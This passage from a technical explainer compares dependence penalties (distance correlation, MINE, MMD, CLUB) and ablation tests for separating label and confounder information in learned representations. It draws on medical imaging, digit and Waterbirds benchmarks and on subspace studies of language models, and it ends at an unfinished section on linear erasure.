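Distance correlation compares the distances between images in one block with the distances between the same images in the other. Take the table of distances between the label blocks of $n$ images, subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, and add the overall mean. Call the result $A$, and let $B$ be the same table for the background block. Then

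$$\mathrm{dCov}(z_y, z_c) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{dCor}(z_y, z_c) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(z_y, z_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(z_y, z_y)\,\mathrm{dCov}(z_c, z_c)}} .$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and as the number of images grows, it approaches 0 only if the blocks are independent. In the earlier example with four images, it is 0 for the independent blocks, 1 for the copied ones, and 0.53 when half of the background block leaks into the label block.

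*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) links distance covariance to kernel measures of dependence. With the kernel $k(x,x') = \tfrac12(\lVert x\rVert + \lVert x'\rVert - \lVert x - x'\rVert)$ on both variables, HSIC is a quarter of the squared distance covariance, because centring removes the first two terms and leaves $-\tfrac12 A_{ij}$, where $A_{ij}$ is the centred distance.

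Distance correlation is also harder to evade by shrinking a leak. In the earlier example of a background leak scaled by $s$, lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.01 reduces linear CKA almost to zero, but distance correlation falls only from 0.82 to 0.07. For small $s$, distance correlation is about $\sqrt{s/2}$, so a hundredfold reduction in the leak lowers the penalty about tenfold.

The second penalty is an estimate of mutual information called MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced. It relies on an inequality that holds for every function $T$ for which the averages are finite:

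$$I(z_y; z_c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}\big[T(z_y, z_c)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(z_y, z_c)}\big].$$

The two blocks come from the same image in the joint pairs and from different images in the shuffled pairs. MINE trains a neural network $T$ to make the right-hand side as large as possible and uses the resulting value as its estimate. The encoder then learns to make that estimate small.

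The third penalty, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much two distributions differ. Müller and Berens applied it to the distributions of label blocks and background blocks.

Adversarial training uses a single code without blocks. A second classifier learns to predict the confounder from this code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. To do this, training reverses the sign of the second classifier's gradient before passing it to the encoder.

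### Results on chest X-rays

Müller and Berens measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. Chance is 50%. To measure leakage, they predicted each patient's sex from the label block by majority vote among the 30 images with the nearest label blocks. The test images were balanced, so chance is again 50%.

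| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, reversed | Sex predicted from $z_y$ | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 79 | 46 | 85 | 6 |
| Group balancing | 88 | 84 | 67 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 69 | 19 |
| Adversarial + balancing | 85 | 72 | 61 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76 | 14 |
| Distance correlation + balancing | 88 | 85 | 54 | 3 |
| MINE | 88 | 85 | 52 | 52 |
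| MINE + balancing | 86 | 84 | 50 | 23 |
| MMD | 74 | 49 | 82 | 5 |
| MMD + balancing | 82 | 77 | 60 | 1 |

For adversarial training, which has no blocks, the leakage figure refers to the whole code.

Without mitigation, the classifier performed slightly worse than chance once the correlation reversed. Balancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Distance correlation alone recovered almost none of it, but matched the best result when combined with balancing.

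Penalizing dependence works against separating the attributes when they are correlated, which partly explains this. If each block held exactly its own attribute, the distance correlation would be 0.9 on the original training data and 0 after balancing. Noisy estimates may also have contributed, because Müller and Berens used batches of 50 X-rays. Without balancing, such a batch would contain on average only two or three images from the rare groups. Distance correlation alone was more useful on the other two datasets, where the batches had 900 and 256 images.

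### Equal accuracy, unequal separation

On the reversed X-rays, balancing alone had an AUROC of 84 and balancing with distance correlation had 85, with standard deviations of 5 and 4 points across the five models. The two methods are indistinguishable by AUROC, but sex was predictable from the label block with 67% accuracy after balancing alone and only 54% with distance correlation added.

The AUROC depends on the classifier's score, which uses only one direction of the two-dimensional label block. Suppose that $z_y = (y, c)$, where $c$ is the patient's sex, and that the classifier's weights are $(1, 0)$. The classifier ignores $c$, so its AUROC is perfect under any correlation between $y$ and $c$, even though the block still contains $c$. Balancing does not penalize the encoder for keeping $c$, and a new classifier fitted to the block on correlated data could use it.

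The contrast was greater on the digits. The table shows the AUROC under reversed correlation and the accuracy of predicting the confounder from the label block.

| Method | Morpho-MNIST, AUROC | Morpho-MNIST, leakage | OCT, AUROC | OCT, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 88 | 80 | 74 | 84 |
| Group balancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 80 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 64 | 88 | 77 |
| Distance correlation + balancing | 98 | 52 | 98 | 55 |
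| MINE | 98 | 48 | 97 | 53 |
| MMD | 91 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD + balancing | 97 | 98 | 93 | 96 |

Balancing raised the AUROC on Morpho-MNIST by nine points but did not make stroke thickness any less predictable from the label block. On OCT, the methods that achieved better separation also had a higher AUROC than balancing, though balancing's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of nine points.

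Nearest neighbours can also miss leakage. If the encoder shrinks the confounder until it hardly affects the distances between images, the 30 nearest neighbours will include about as many men as women, although a linear classifier could still recover each patient's sex. Müller and Berens found that the label blocks lay almost along a line when they used distance correlation and balancing. The second direction may be empty, because one direction is enough to encode a binary label and no reconstruction loss requires more, or it may contain the shrunken confounder. Giving both directions equal variance before searching for neighbours would help to distinguish these cases.

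The benefit of mitigation also depended on how strongly the attributes were correlated in training. On Morpho-MNIST, no method improved substantially on ordinary training when at most 85% of the thick digits were high. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points under reversed correlation. On CheXpert, several methods already helped when the corresponding share was between 70% and 85%. This may be because an effusion is harder to recognise than a digit. In the Gaussian example of Funke and colleagues, noise in the reading of one attribute makes the other useful.

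### MMD between blocks does not measure dependence

MMD was designed for a different task. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, for example whether measurements of the same tissue type from two laboratories are comparable. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from a distribution $p$, and $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from $q$, then

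$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p, q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, u) + \mathbb{E}\,k(u, u').$$

With a universal kernel, this is zero exactly when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution.

Müller and Berens took $p$ to be the distribution of $z_y$ and $q$ the distribution of $z_c$, so their penalty compares the two marginals. It averages the similarity of every label block in the batch to every background block, regardless of which image each came from. Shuffling the background blocks among the images would destroy any dependence but leave the penalty unchanged, so it cannot measure dependence.

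If the background block is a copy of the label block, each block completely determines the other, but the MMD between their distributions is zero because the distributions are identical. In the example with four images, the MMD is zero for both the independent and the copied blocks, while linear HSIC is 0 for the independent blocks and 1.78 for the copied ones. Conversely, adding 10 to every background block makes the MMD large, even though independent blocks stay independent.

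The printed estimator even slightly favours copying. It excludes the similarity of an image to itself from the first and third terms but not from the middle one. For a batch of $N$ images with identical blocks and a kernel whose maximum is 1, it gives

$$-\frac{2}{N}(1 - m),$$

where $m$ is the average similarity between different images. Independent blocks with the same distribution average zero, so an exact copy has a lower penalty than a proper separation.

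HSIC avoids this fault because it measures the same distance between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals, which depends on how the blocks are paired. Comparing the label blocks of men with those of women would also be a valid use of the distance, because the label block is independent of sex if those two distributions are equal.

The results fit this explanation. With MMD and balancing, the confounder was predictable from the label block with 98% accuracy on Morpho-MNIST and 96% on OCT, both higher than without mitigation. On OCT, the presence of drusen was also predictable from the background block with 80% accuracy, compared with 54% after balancing alone. Two numbers are enough to store two binary attributes, so each block can hold both attributes while the two blocks have the same distribution. The formula is a simpler explanation than Müller and Berens's suggestion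 that kernel measures may be sensitive to the distribution of the features.

CheXpert is a partial exception, since adding MMD to balancing lowered leakage from 67% to 60%. But it also lowered the AUROC under reversed correlation from 84 to 77, and the accuracy of predicting sex from its own block from 90% to 77%, so the blocks may have contained less information of every kind. These results are not evidence against HSIC, especially since distance correlation, which is based on HSIC with a distance kernel, did well after balancing.

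### Minimising a lower bound

MINE measures dependence by estimating a lower bound on mutual information. Raising this bound guarantees that the mutual information is at least that large, but lowering it doesn't guarantee that the mutual information falls, because the encoder can change the dependence into a form that $T$ fails to detect.

In the earlier example of zero covariance, $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 and $b = a^2$. If $T$ can only have the form $T(a,b) = wab$, its average over joint pairs is zero because $ab = a^3$ averages zero. The logarithmic term is never negative, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent, which is zero. The best lower bound is therefore zero, although $a$ and $b$ share 0.92 bits. A more flexible network would detect this dependence, but the encoder might then produce another form of dependence that the network does not detect.

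Funke and colleagues make the same objection to minimising lower bounds and describe an upper bound called CLUB as a more principled objective. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, define it as

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}\big[\log p(z_c \mid z_y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log p(z_c \mid z_y)\big].$$

CLUB measures how much better the label block predicts its own image's background block than that of a random image. Its first term also appears in the mutual information, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[\log p(z_c \mid z_y)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z_c)]$, so the two differ only in their second terms. Since $p(z_c)$ is the average of $p(z_c \mid z_y)$ over all label blocks, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts the smaller quantity. It is therefore never below the mutual information, and equals it only when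 the blocks are independent.

CLUB can be a loose upper bound on mutual information when the dependence is strong. For the two binary attributes in these training sets, CLUB is 1.91 bits, while their mutual information is 0.71 bits. The gap matters less for minimisation, because pushing an upper bound to zero also forces the mutual information to zero.

The guarantee requires the true conditional distribution $p(z_c \mid z_y)$, which is unknown for learned blocks. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a neural network's approximation $q(z_c \mid z_y)$. The error is then a difference of two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another:

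$$I_{\mathrm{vCLUB}} - I = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_y)p(z_c)\,\Vert\, q\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_y, z_c)\,\Vert\, q\big), \qquad q = q(z_c \mid z_y)\,p(z_y).$$

The result is still an upper bound if $q$ is at least as close to the distribution of joint pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. If it is not, the estimate falls short of the mutual information by no more than the divergence between the distribution of joint pairs and $q$, which is small when $q$ is accurate. But if $q$ ignores the label block, the two averages in CLUB cancel and the estimate is zero no matter how strong the dependence is. In practice, CLUB therefore depends on $q$, a second network, staying accurate as the encoder changes, so Cheng and colleagues update $q$ each time the encoder does.

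### Variance and sample size

Even with the best possible $T$, MINE's estimate can be very noisy. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that for a large number $n$ of shuffled pairs, its variance is at least about

$$\frac{e^{I} - 1}{n},$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Each additional nat therefore multiplies the number of pairs needed for the same precision by at least about 2.7.

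The difficulty comes from the average of $e^T$ over shuffled pairs, which a few rare pairs with a very high $T$ can dominate. A sample may contain none of these pairs. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a related limit for every estimator. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use $N$ samples to guarantee with high confidence a lower bound above $2\ln N + 5$ nats. This contradicted a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues that accurate estimates are possible from far fewer samples, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

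CLUB avoids the average of exponentials. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on 20-dimensional variables with 2 to 10 nats of mutual information, it had a lower mean squared error than MINE and the other estimators they tried.

### Why MINE worked all the same

The benchmark was an easy case for MINE because the two attributes share only 0.5 nats of mutual information in the training data, far below the range in which variance becomes unmanageable. At this level, with batches of 900 images, the theoretical minimum for the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.03 nats. The estimate should become more stable as the penalty reduces the dependence. Song and Ermon's experiments on images support this, since MINE correctly gave values near zero for independent variables and failed mainly when the mutual information was large.

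The blocks also had only two dimensions each. Belghazi and colleagues found that MINE was almost exact for pairs of one-dimensional Gaussian variables. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) gives an error bound with a sampling term proportional to $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ for $d$-dimensional variables and $n$ samples. Increasing $d$ from 2 to 128, the size of the group-aware autoencoder's label block for ResNet-50, would multiply this term by 512. The bound describes the worst case and applies to a simpler network, but it suggests that MINE's success may not carry over to such large blocks.

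Müller and Berens also kept $T$ close to its optimum by training it on many more batches after each encoder update. When $T$ is optimal, the lower bound equals the mutual information, and a small step that lowers one also lowers the other. The objection to minimising a lower bound is therefore weaker if the encoder changes slowly enough for $T$ to stay close to optimal.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments also show that whether a bound is upper or lower does not determine how well it works. They trained classifiers on one set of images and tested them on another, using one block for content and one for the image's source. When they transferred from plain handwritten digits to a modified version called MNIST-M, accuracy was 59.9% without adaptation, 88.4% with MINE, and about 76% with each of two older upper bounds, one of which was numerically unstable. CLUB reached 94.6% in its faster version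 and beat MINE on all six transfers. Müller and Berens did not include CLUB in their comparison.

Song and Ermon warn that success with estimators like MINE may have little to do with mutual information. However, the separate nearest-neighbour test predicted sex from MINE's label block with only 52% accuracy, so the penalty did reduce leakage, however accurate its estimates were.

MINE's advantage over distance correlation without balancing may partly reflect how strongly each penalty acted. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark on the digits and X-rays, found that MINE lowered the AUROC for effusion under the training correlation from 98.5 to 93.8, while distance correlation left it at 98.3. MINE had evidently removed information about sex from the label block that was useful in training.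 Distance correlation had barely changed the classifier, and a larger weight might have made it more effective.

MINE took much longer to train than distance correlation with balancing. Müller and Berens report training times of 52 minutes versus 3 on CheXpert, 501 versus 3 on Morpho-MNIST, and 76 versus 10 on OCT. Adding balancing to MINE shortened its training to 103 minutes on Morpho-MNIST and 23 on CheXpert without clearly improving its accuracy. MINE also doesn't reduce the annotation needed, because the classifier on the background block needs the same confounder labels as balancing.

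## What the residual block holds, and testing blocks by ablation

A linear autoencoder, unlike the networks of Müller and Berens, needs a residual block for whatever neither label describes. Saha and colleagues examined what this third block holds in a linear split. They also removed blocks from working networks, one at a time, to test whether the networks' behaviour depended on them.

### Permutations, rotations and invertible maps

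The method multiplies the representation $z$ by a square matrix $E$ and divides the result into one block for each of two functions and a residual block. A function can be a task the network performs or a property of its input. The matrix comes from one of three families. A permutation only reorders the numbers in $z$. A rotation mixes them but preserves all distances. An invertible map can also stretch and shear, within a limit on its condition number. Each family includes the one before it.

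The earlier example of linear mixing shows how permutations, rotations, and general invertible maps differ. Let the representation be $z = (y + \tfrac12 c,\ \tfrac12 y + c)$, where $y$ is the bird and $c$ the background. After a permutation, both coordinates still depend on both attributes. A rotation can produce the coordinate $(2z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt5 = 1.5y/\sqrt5$, which depends only on the bird, but the perpendicular coordinate is then $(z_1 + 2z_2)/\sqrt5 = (2y + 2.5c)/\sqrt5$, which still mixes the two. A general invertible map can recover $y$ and $c$ separately.

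When the functions are tasks, Saha and colleagues train $E$ together with a linear readout on each function block, and each readout learns to produce the correct output for its block's task. The readout losses take the place of the two classification losses in the generic objective. A reconstruction loss is unnecessary because $E^{-1}$ recovers $z$ exactly.

They use no independence penalty, arguing that each loss acts on its own coordinates, which keeps the blocks geometrically separate. But separate coordinates can still be statistically dependent. Even if the data had equal variance in every direction, a map with a condition number of 10 could produce a correlation of up to 0.98 between a number in one block and a number in another. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the blocks really separate the functions.

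### Setting a block to zero

The test is ablation. At every time step, Saha and colleagues compute $Ez$, set one block to zero, map the result back and let the network continue. If $M$ is a diagonal matrix with zeros for the removed block and ones elsewhere, the network continues with

$$z' = E^{-1} M E\, z .$$

In the example, removing the background gives $z' = (y,\ \tfrac12 y)$, which is exactly the bird's contribution to the representation.

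Shrinking a leak does not hide it from this test. If $E$ scales a leaked signal down a hundredfold, $E^{-1}$ scales it back up, so $z'$ stays the same. HSIC and nearest-neighbour tests, by contrast, depend on scale. Recombining the numbers within a block does not change $z'$ either, so a successful ablation is not evidence about the individual directions in the block. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the same warning about subspaces in general.

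The blocks show a double dissociation if removing the first impairs only the first function and removing the second impairs only the second. To measure this, let $\Delta_i^{\text{own}}$ be the drop in accuracy on task $i$ when its own block is missing, and $\Delta_i^{\text{other}}$ the drop when the other task's block is missing. The double dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(\Delta_1^{\text{own}}, \Delta_2^{\text{own}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\text{other}}, \Delta_2^{\text{other}})\big).$$

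It takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the stronger side effect.

### Separating tasks in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues applied the test to recurrent networks, which update an internal state as their input arrives. Each network had 256 units and performed 11 tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The activation function was either softplus, whose output is always positive, or tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Earlier work had found groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

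| Kind of split | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a learned permutation reached only 0.08, so the separation appeared only when the map could mix units. In the softplus networks, the invertible map did slightly worse than the rotation. Every rotation is an invertible map, so training had evidently not found the best invertible map. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version of each map with the largest estimated selective effects, which favours dissociation, but they ran the final test on new trials.

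The method does not produce a dissociation for every pair of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli and the second was to make the same comparison with a delay. These tasks share most of their computation, and the index never exceeded 0.05 in softplus networks and was zero in tanh networks.

A simpler experiment shows the effect of removing each block, including the residual. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a context signal that told them which of the two to report. Single units and rotations gave an index near zero. With invertible maps, the average accuracies were:

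| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended effect is a drop of 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6 points, so the index is about 0.28. This is stronger than it looks, because guessing is right half the time and accuracy would fall only about 37 points if the network lost a function completely.

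Saha and colleagues checked whether a flexible enough map could produce this result from any network. The index averaged 0.001 for random maps that stretched the representation by the same factors as the learned ones, and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. The learned maps had therefore captured something specific to the two tasks.

### Content, style and the residual

In vision networks, Saha and colleagues tested only what they could read from the blocks. They trained the content block to produce similar vectors for the same scene in different painting styles, and the style block to produce similar vectors for different scenes in the same style. Their test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles. For Swin-Base with an invertible map, an image's nearest neighbours shared its content 5.3 times as often in the content block as in the style block. The ratio was 2.6 with a rotation and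 1.0 with a permutation. With shuffled labels, it was near 1 for all three maps.

Part of the advantage of invertible maps may come from scale, because a nearest-neighbour test misses style that the map has shrunk but not removed from the content block. Some of the learned maps had condition numbers around 10,000, so they could easily shrink style enough for this to happen.

With an invertible map, the content and style ratios for ResNet-50 were both only 1.17, even though the group-aware autoencoder had improved ResNet-50 more than the other two networks. Painting style, which affects the whole image, is evidently not a reliable stand-in for a background.

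To see what the residual contains, Saha and colleagues trained a split without style labels. They trained one block to hold the exact content of a stylised image and another to hold its category. The exact content determines the category, so the two cannot be independent, and the split failed as expected. An image's nearest neighbour had the same style 19.4% of the time in the residual, 15.2% in the category block and 14.1% in the content block, compared with about 1% by chance. The residual held the most style information, but the other two blocks also held plenty because nothing in the loss discouraged it.

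In the colour-motion experiment, removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains or supports information that is either shared by the tasks or redundant. Redundancy is less likely, because removing only the motion block reduced motion decisions to guessing. The residual therefore held no second copy of the motion information that the network could use without that block. It more likely supports something that both decisions need, perhaps the context signal. But the residual also made up at least 156 of the 256 directions, and setting so many to zero could disturb a network whatever they contain. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from this.

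### A residual trained only by reconstruction

The residual in Darbinyan and colleagues' autoencoder is similar, because only the reconstruction loss acts on it. It probably contains attributes that neither label describes, such as the bird's pose, but the label block may contain them too. Training classifiers for the bird and the background on the residual $z_n$ alone would show how much information it contains about each.

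A residual can do more harm when the final classifier has access to it. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise 200 bird species from a residual and a block of labelled concepts, such as feather colour and beak shape. The correct concepts were enough to identify the species with 99% accuracy, so the residual was unnecessary. To test which block the classifier relied on, they replaced one block with the same block from a random image, because the classifier normally encounters such values, unlike zeros.

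| Penalty between concepts and residual | Intact | Concepts replaced | Residual replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance | 79% | 61% | 16% |
| Mutual information (CLUB) | 76% | 19% | 44% |

Without a penalty, the classifier barely used the concepts. The covariance penalty only partly corrected this, while the mutual information penalty made the classifier rely mainly on the concepts but lowered accuracy by three points. Here the residual was trained to help predict the species, which encourages it to duplicate the concepts more strongly than training for reconstruction does. The experiment still shows that a penalty that includes the residual can change what a classifier uses, whereas the Waterbirds penalty covers only $z_y$ and $z_c$.

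### Finding blocks without labels

A residual may also combine several unlabelled attributes. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the representations of language models into blocks using no labels at all. They look for a rotation that makes the blocks as independent as possible. The quantity they aim to lower is the total correlation, which extends mutual information to more than two blocks:

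$$C = \sum_s H(z_s) - H(z) .$$

A rotation does not change the entropy $H(z)$ of the whole representation, so lowering $C$ means lowering the entropies of the individual blocks. Suppose the bird $y$ and the background $c$ are independent fair coin flips. If one block contains $y$ and the other $c$, each block has an entropy of 1 bit, the whole representation has 2 bits, and $C = 0$. After a 45-degree rotation, the blocks contain multiples of $y + c$ and $y - c$. Each takes three values and has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so $C$ is 1 bit.

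Huang and Hahn find each vector's nearest neighbour within each block and adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance between them. This avoids calculating entropies during training, since neighbours tend to be close when a block has low entropy. Unlike a general invertible map, a rotation cannot reduce these distances by shrinking everything. They start with small blocks of equal size, regularly estimate the mutual information between pairs of blocks, and merge the pairs for which it is too high.

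They tested the blocks of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by patching, which replaces one block's values with those from an altered input. One test used sentences that give the year a war began, say 1732, and break off halfway through the year it ended, so the two missing digits should form a number above 32. Patching one block with values from a sentence in which the war began in 1701 lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 points. No other block had an effect above 5.4 points. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were; it is 0 if all blocks matter equally and close to 1 if only one does. It averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.38 for the better of two versions of PCA. They had chosen the best of 24 settings on these same tests, but even the worst scored 0.52.

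Some blocks represented things an experimenter might not have thought to label, such as the position in the text, its topic, or whether the current word had occurred before. One block was hard to interpret because almost all its vectors pointed in the same direction, yet it had by far the largest effect in one of the five tests. A supervised split would have left such a block in the residual.

The search can also find a double dissociation even when the two functions aren't specified in advance. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger language model, texts with a false statement, for example that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. They then asked it to complete the same sentence, which it could do from the text or from what it had learned in training. Patching one block affected only its use of learned knowledge, and patching another affected only its use of the text.

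On Waterbirds, however, a search for independent blocks could find the wrong ones because bird and background are correlated. In the original training set, bird $y$ and background $c$ share 0.54 bits of mutual information, but $y + c$ and $y - c$ share only 0.29. If $y$ and $c$ had equal scale and perpendicular directions, the search would select blocks for their sum and difference over blocks for each attribute. Balancing the groups would remove this bias, but it requires the labels the method is meant to do without.

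### Readable information and used information

An attribute is readable from a block if a classifier trained on the block can predict it. The network uses the block if changing the block changes the network's output. The colour-motion experiment shows that an attribute can be readable without the network using it. Saha and colleagues used regression to find one direction that explained 77% of the variance in the motion evidence and another that explained 76% for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

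Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had found the same contrast in BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They removed the directions from which a linear classifier could read a grammatical property, then compared the drop in word-prediction accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. A classifier could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing the part of speech lowered it from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%.

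*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports that, in a vision transformer trained to count objects, how well the count could be decoded from a vector did not match whether that vector affected the answer. In the last layers, a classifier could read the count from the vector of a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the count was much harder to read from such a vector, yet replacing it could change the answer.

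The size of the mismatch varies. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear classifier that uses a language model's representation to predict whether a statement is true. They removed features that the classifier weighted heavily and checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed for 13% of statements when the model's output was also sensitive to the features, and for 6% when it was not. On statements not used to select the features, the gap narrowed, with rates of 12% and 9%.

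If removing a block has no effect, the network may still use the same information from elsewhere. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the correct answer itself from a model's representation. They suspect that redundant copies remained.

For Waterbirds, leakage measures what is readable from the label block, and worst-group accuracy reflects what the final classifier uses. Neither shows what the pretrained network uses, because ResNet-50 was trained to recognise ImageNet classes, not to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Ablation could test this directly by setting $z_c$ to zero, decoding, and passing the result to the network's original classifier. The learned decoder may not invert the encoder exactly, so the fair comparison is with a decoded representation with nothing removed.

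## Balanced retraining and linear erasure as alternatives

The group-aware autoencoder needs a class label and a background label for every training image. The same labels can be used to fit an ordinary linear classifier to data in which all four groups are equally frequent, or to compute a projection that removes the background. Neither method splits the representation, and both are far simpler than the autoencoder. For ResNet-50, the autoencoder's encoder alone has about 4.2 million weights, while a linear classifier has 2,049.

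### Retraining only the last layer

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues first train a whole network on the original data, without group labels. They then discard the last layer, keep the rest fixed, and fit a new linear classifier to a smaller set in which the groups are balanced.

For Waterbirds, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and built balanced data from the validation set by keeping every image of the smallest group and randomly drawing the same number from each of the others. This left fewer images than the representation has dimensions, so they added a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to zero. They chose the penalty's strength using half of the validation set, then fitted the classifier to ten different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

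Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups with the highest loss, reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy but needs group labels for the entire training set.

A test with the birds on plain grey backgrounds suggests why such a small change is enough. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% and 94%. Even the second network had learnt to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

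### Why 92.9% and 81.7% are not comparable

DFR's result is 11 points above the autoencoder's best result with ResNet-50, but the experiments differ in several ways. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network on Waterbirds before replacing its last layer, whereas Darbinyan and colleagues left the ImageNet network unchanged and trained their classifiers without a penalty on large weights.

DFR and the autoencoder also differ in how much data they use. DFR uses group labels for only the 1,199 validation images, compared with 4,795 training images for the autoencoder. But half of the validation waterbirds are on land. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the test set, DFR had about 133 different images of waterbirds on land, the rarest group, which is more than twice the 56 in the training set.

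Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the network's own training images worked less well than refitting it on held-out images. This is probably because a network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so it is no longer possible to tell from their representations which features would fail on new images. This problem would not arise with the fixed ImageNet network, which had not been trained on any Waterbirds images.

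### The missing baseline

Darbinyan and colleagues did not report a classifier trained on the same balanced data without the autoencoder, so the gain from 60.2% to 81.7% combines the effects of the split and of using group labels. The split would account for most of the gain if a balanced classifier on the original representation stayed near 60%, but it would add little or nothing to accuracy if that classifier also reached about 80%.

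Their reference value of 82.9% for ResNet-50 comes close to such a test, but each classifier behind it learnt from about 514 waterbirds on land. Plain retraining on this representation can evidently match the autoencoder when the rare group is large enough, but this result doesn't show how well it would do with 56 waterbirds on land.

A fair version of the missing experiment would either penalise large weights or cut every group to 56 images, repeating the cut with different random subsets. Showing an unpenalised classifier each waterbird on land 62 times might change very little, because a linear boundary almost certainly separates the ResNet-50 features of the training images perfectly. The max-margin classifier then depends on which images the set contains, not on how often each one appears. Also fitting the final classifier on the label block to balanced data would show whether combining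 the two approaches helps further.

Other evidence favours simple balancing. In their comparison of methods, Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for ordinary training of a whole network on a balanced subset of the Waterbirds training data. On the chest X-rays used by Müller and Berens, balancing alone recovered nearly all the performance lost to a reversed correlation. Neither result is conclusive for a fixed representation.

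### When the representation is at fault

Retraining the last layer can help only if the representation still contains the core feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard core features before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A linear autoencoder on the final representation also cannot recover what an earlier layer has lost.

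Balancing the groups earlier, while the network learns its representation, is less reliable. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. They trained networks from random weights on five datasets, including Waterbirds, and then fitted linear classifiers to balanced data. Resampling the groups during self-supervised training did not consistently improve worst-group accuracy.

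They attribute this to the alterations. On altered Waterbirds images, a classifier confused groups that differed only in bird type 25.3% of the time, and groups that differed only in background 11.2% of the time. The alterations therefore obscure the bird more than the background. A network that learns to ignore their effects may encode the bird less clearly. Changing how often each group appears does not change the alterations.

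Hamidieh and colleagues also use a toy model to argue that a max-margin classifier could then follow the background even when the groups are equally frequent. This cannot happen if the classifier's own training data are balanced and the representation contains the bird exactly, because the background does not separate the classes in balanced data. The measured confusion supports only the weaker claim that the bird may be harder to read from the representation.

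### Linear erasure and zero covariance

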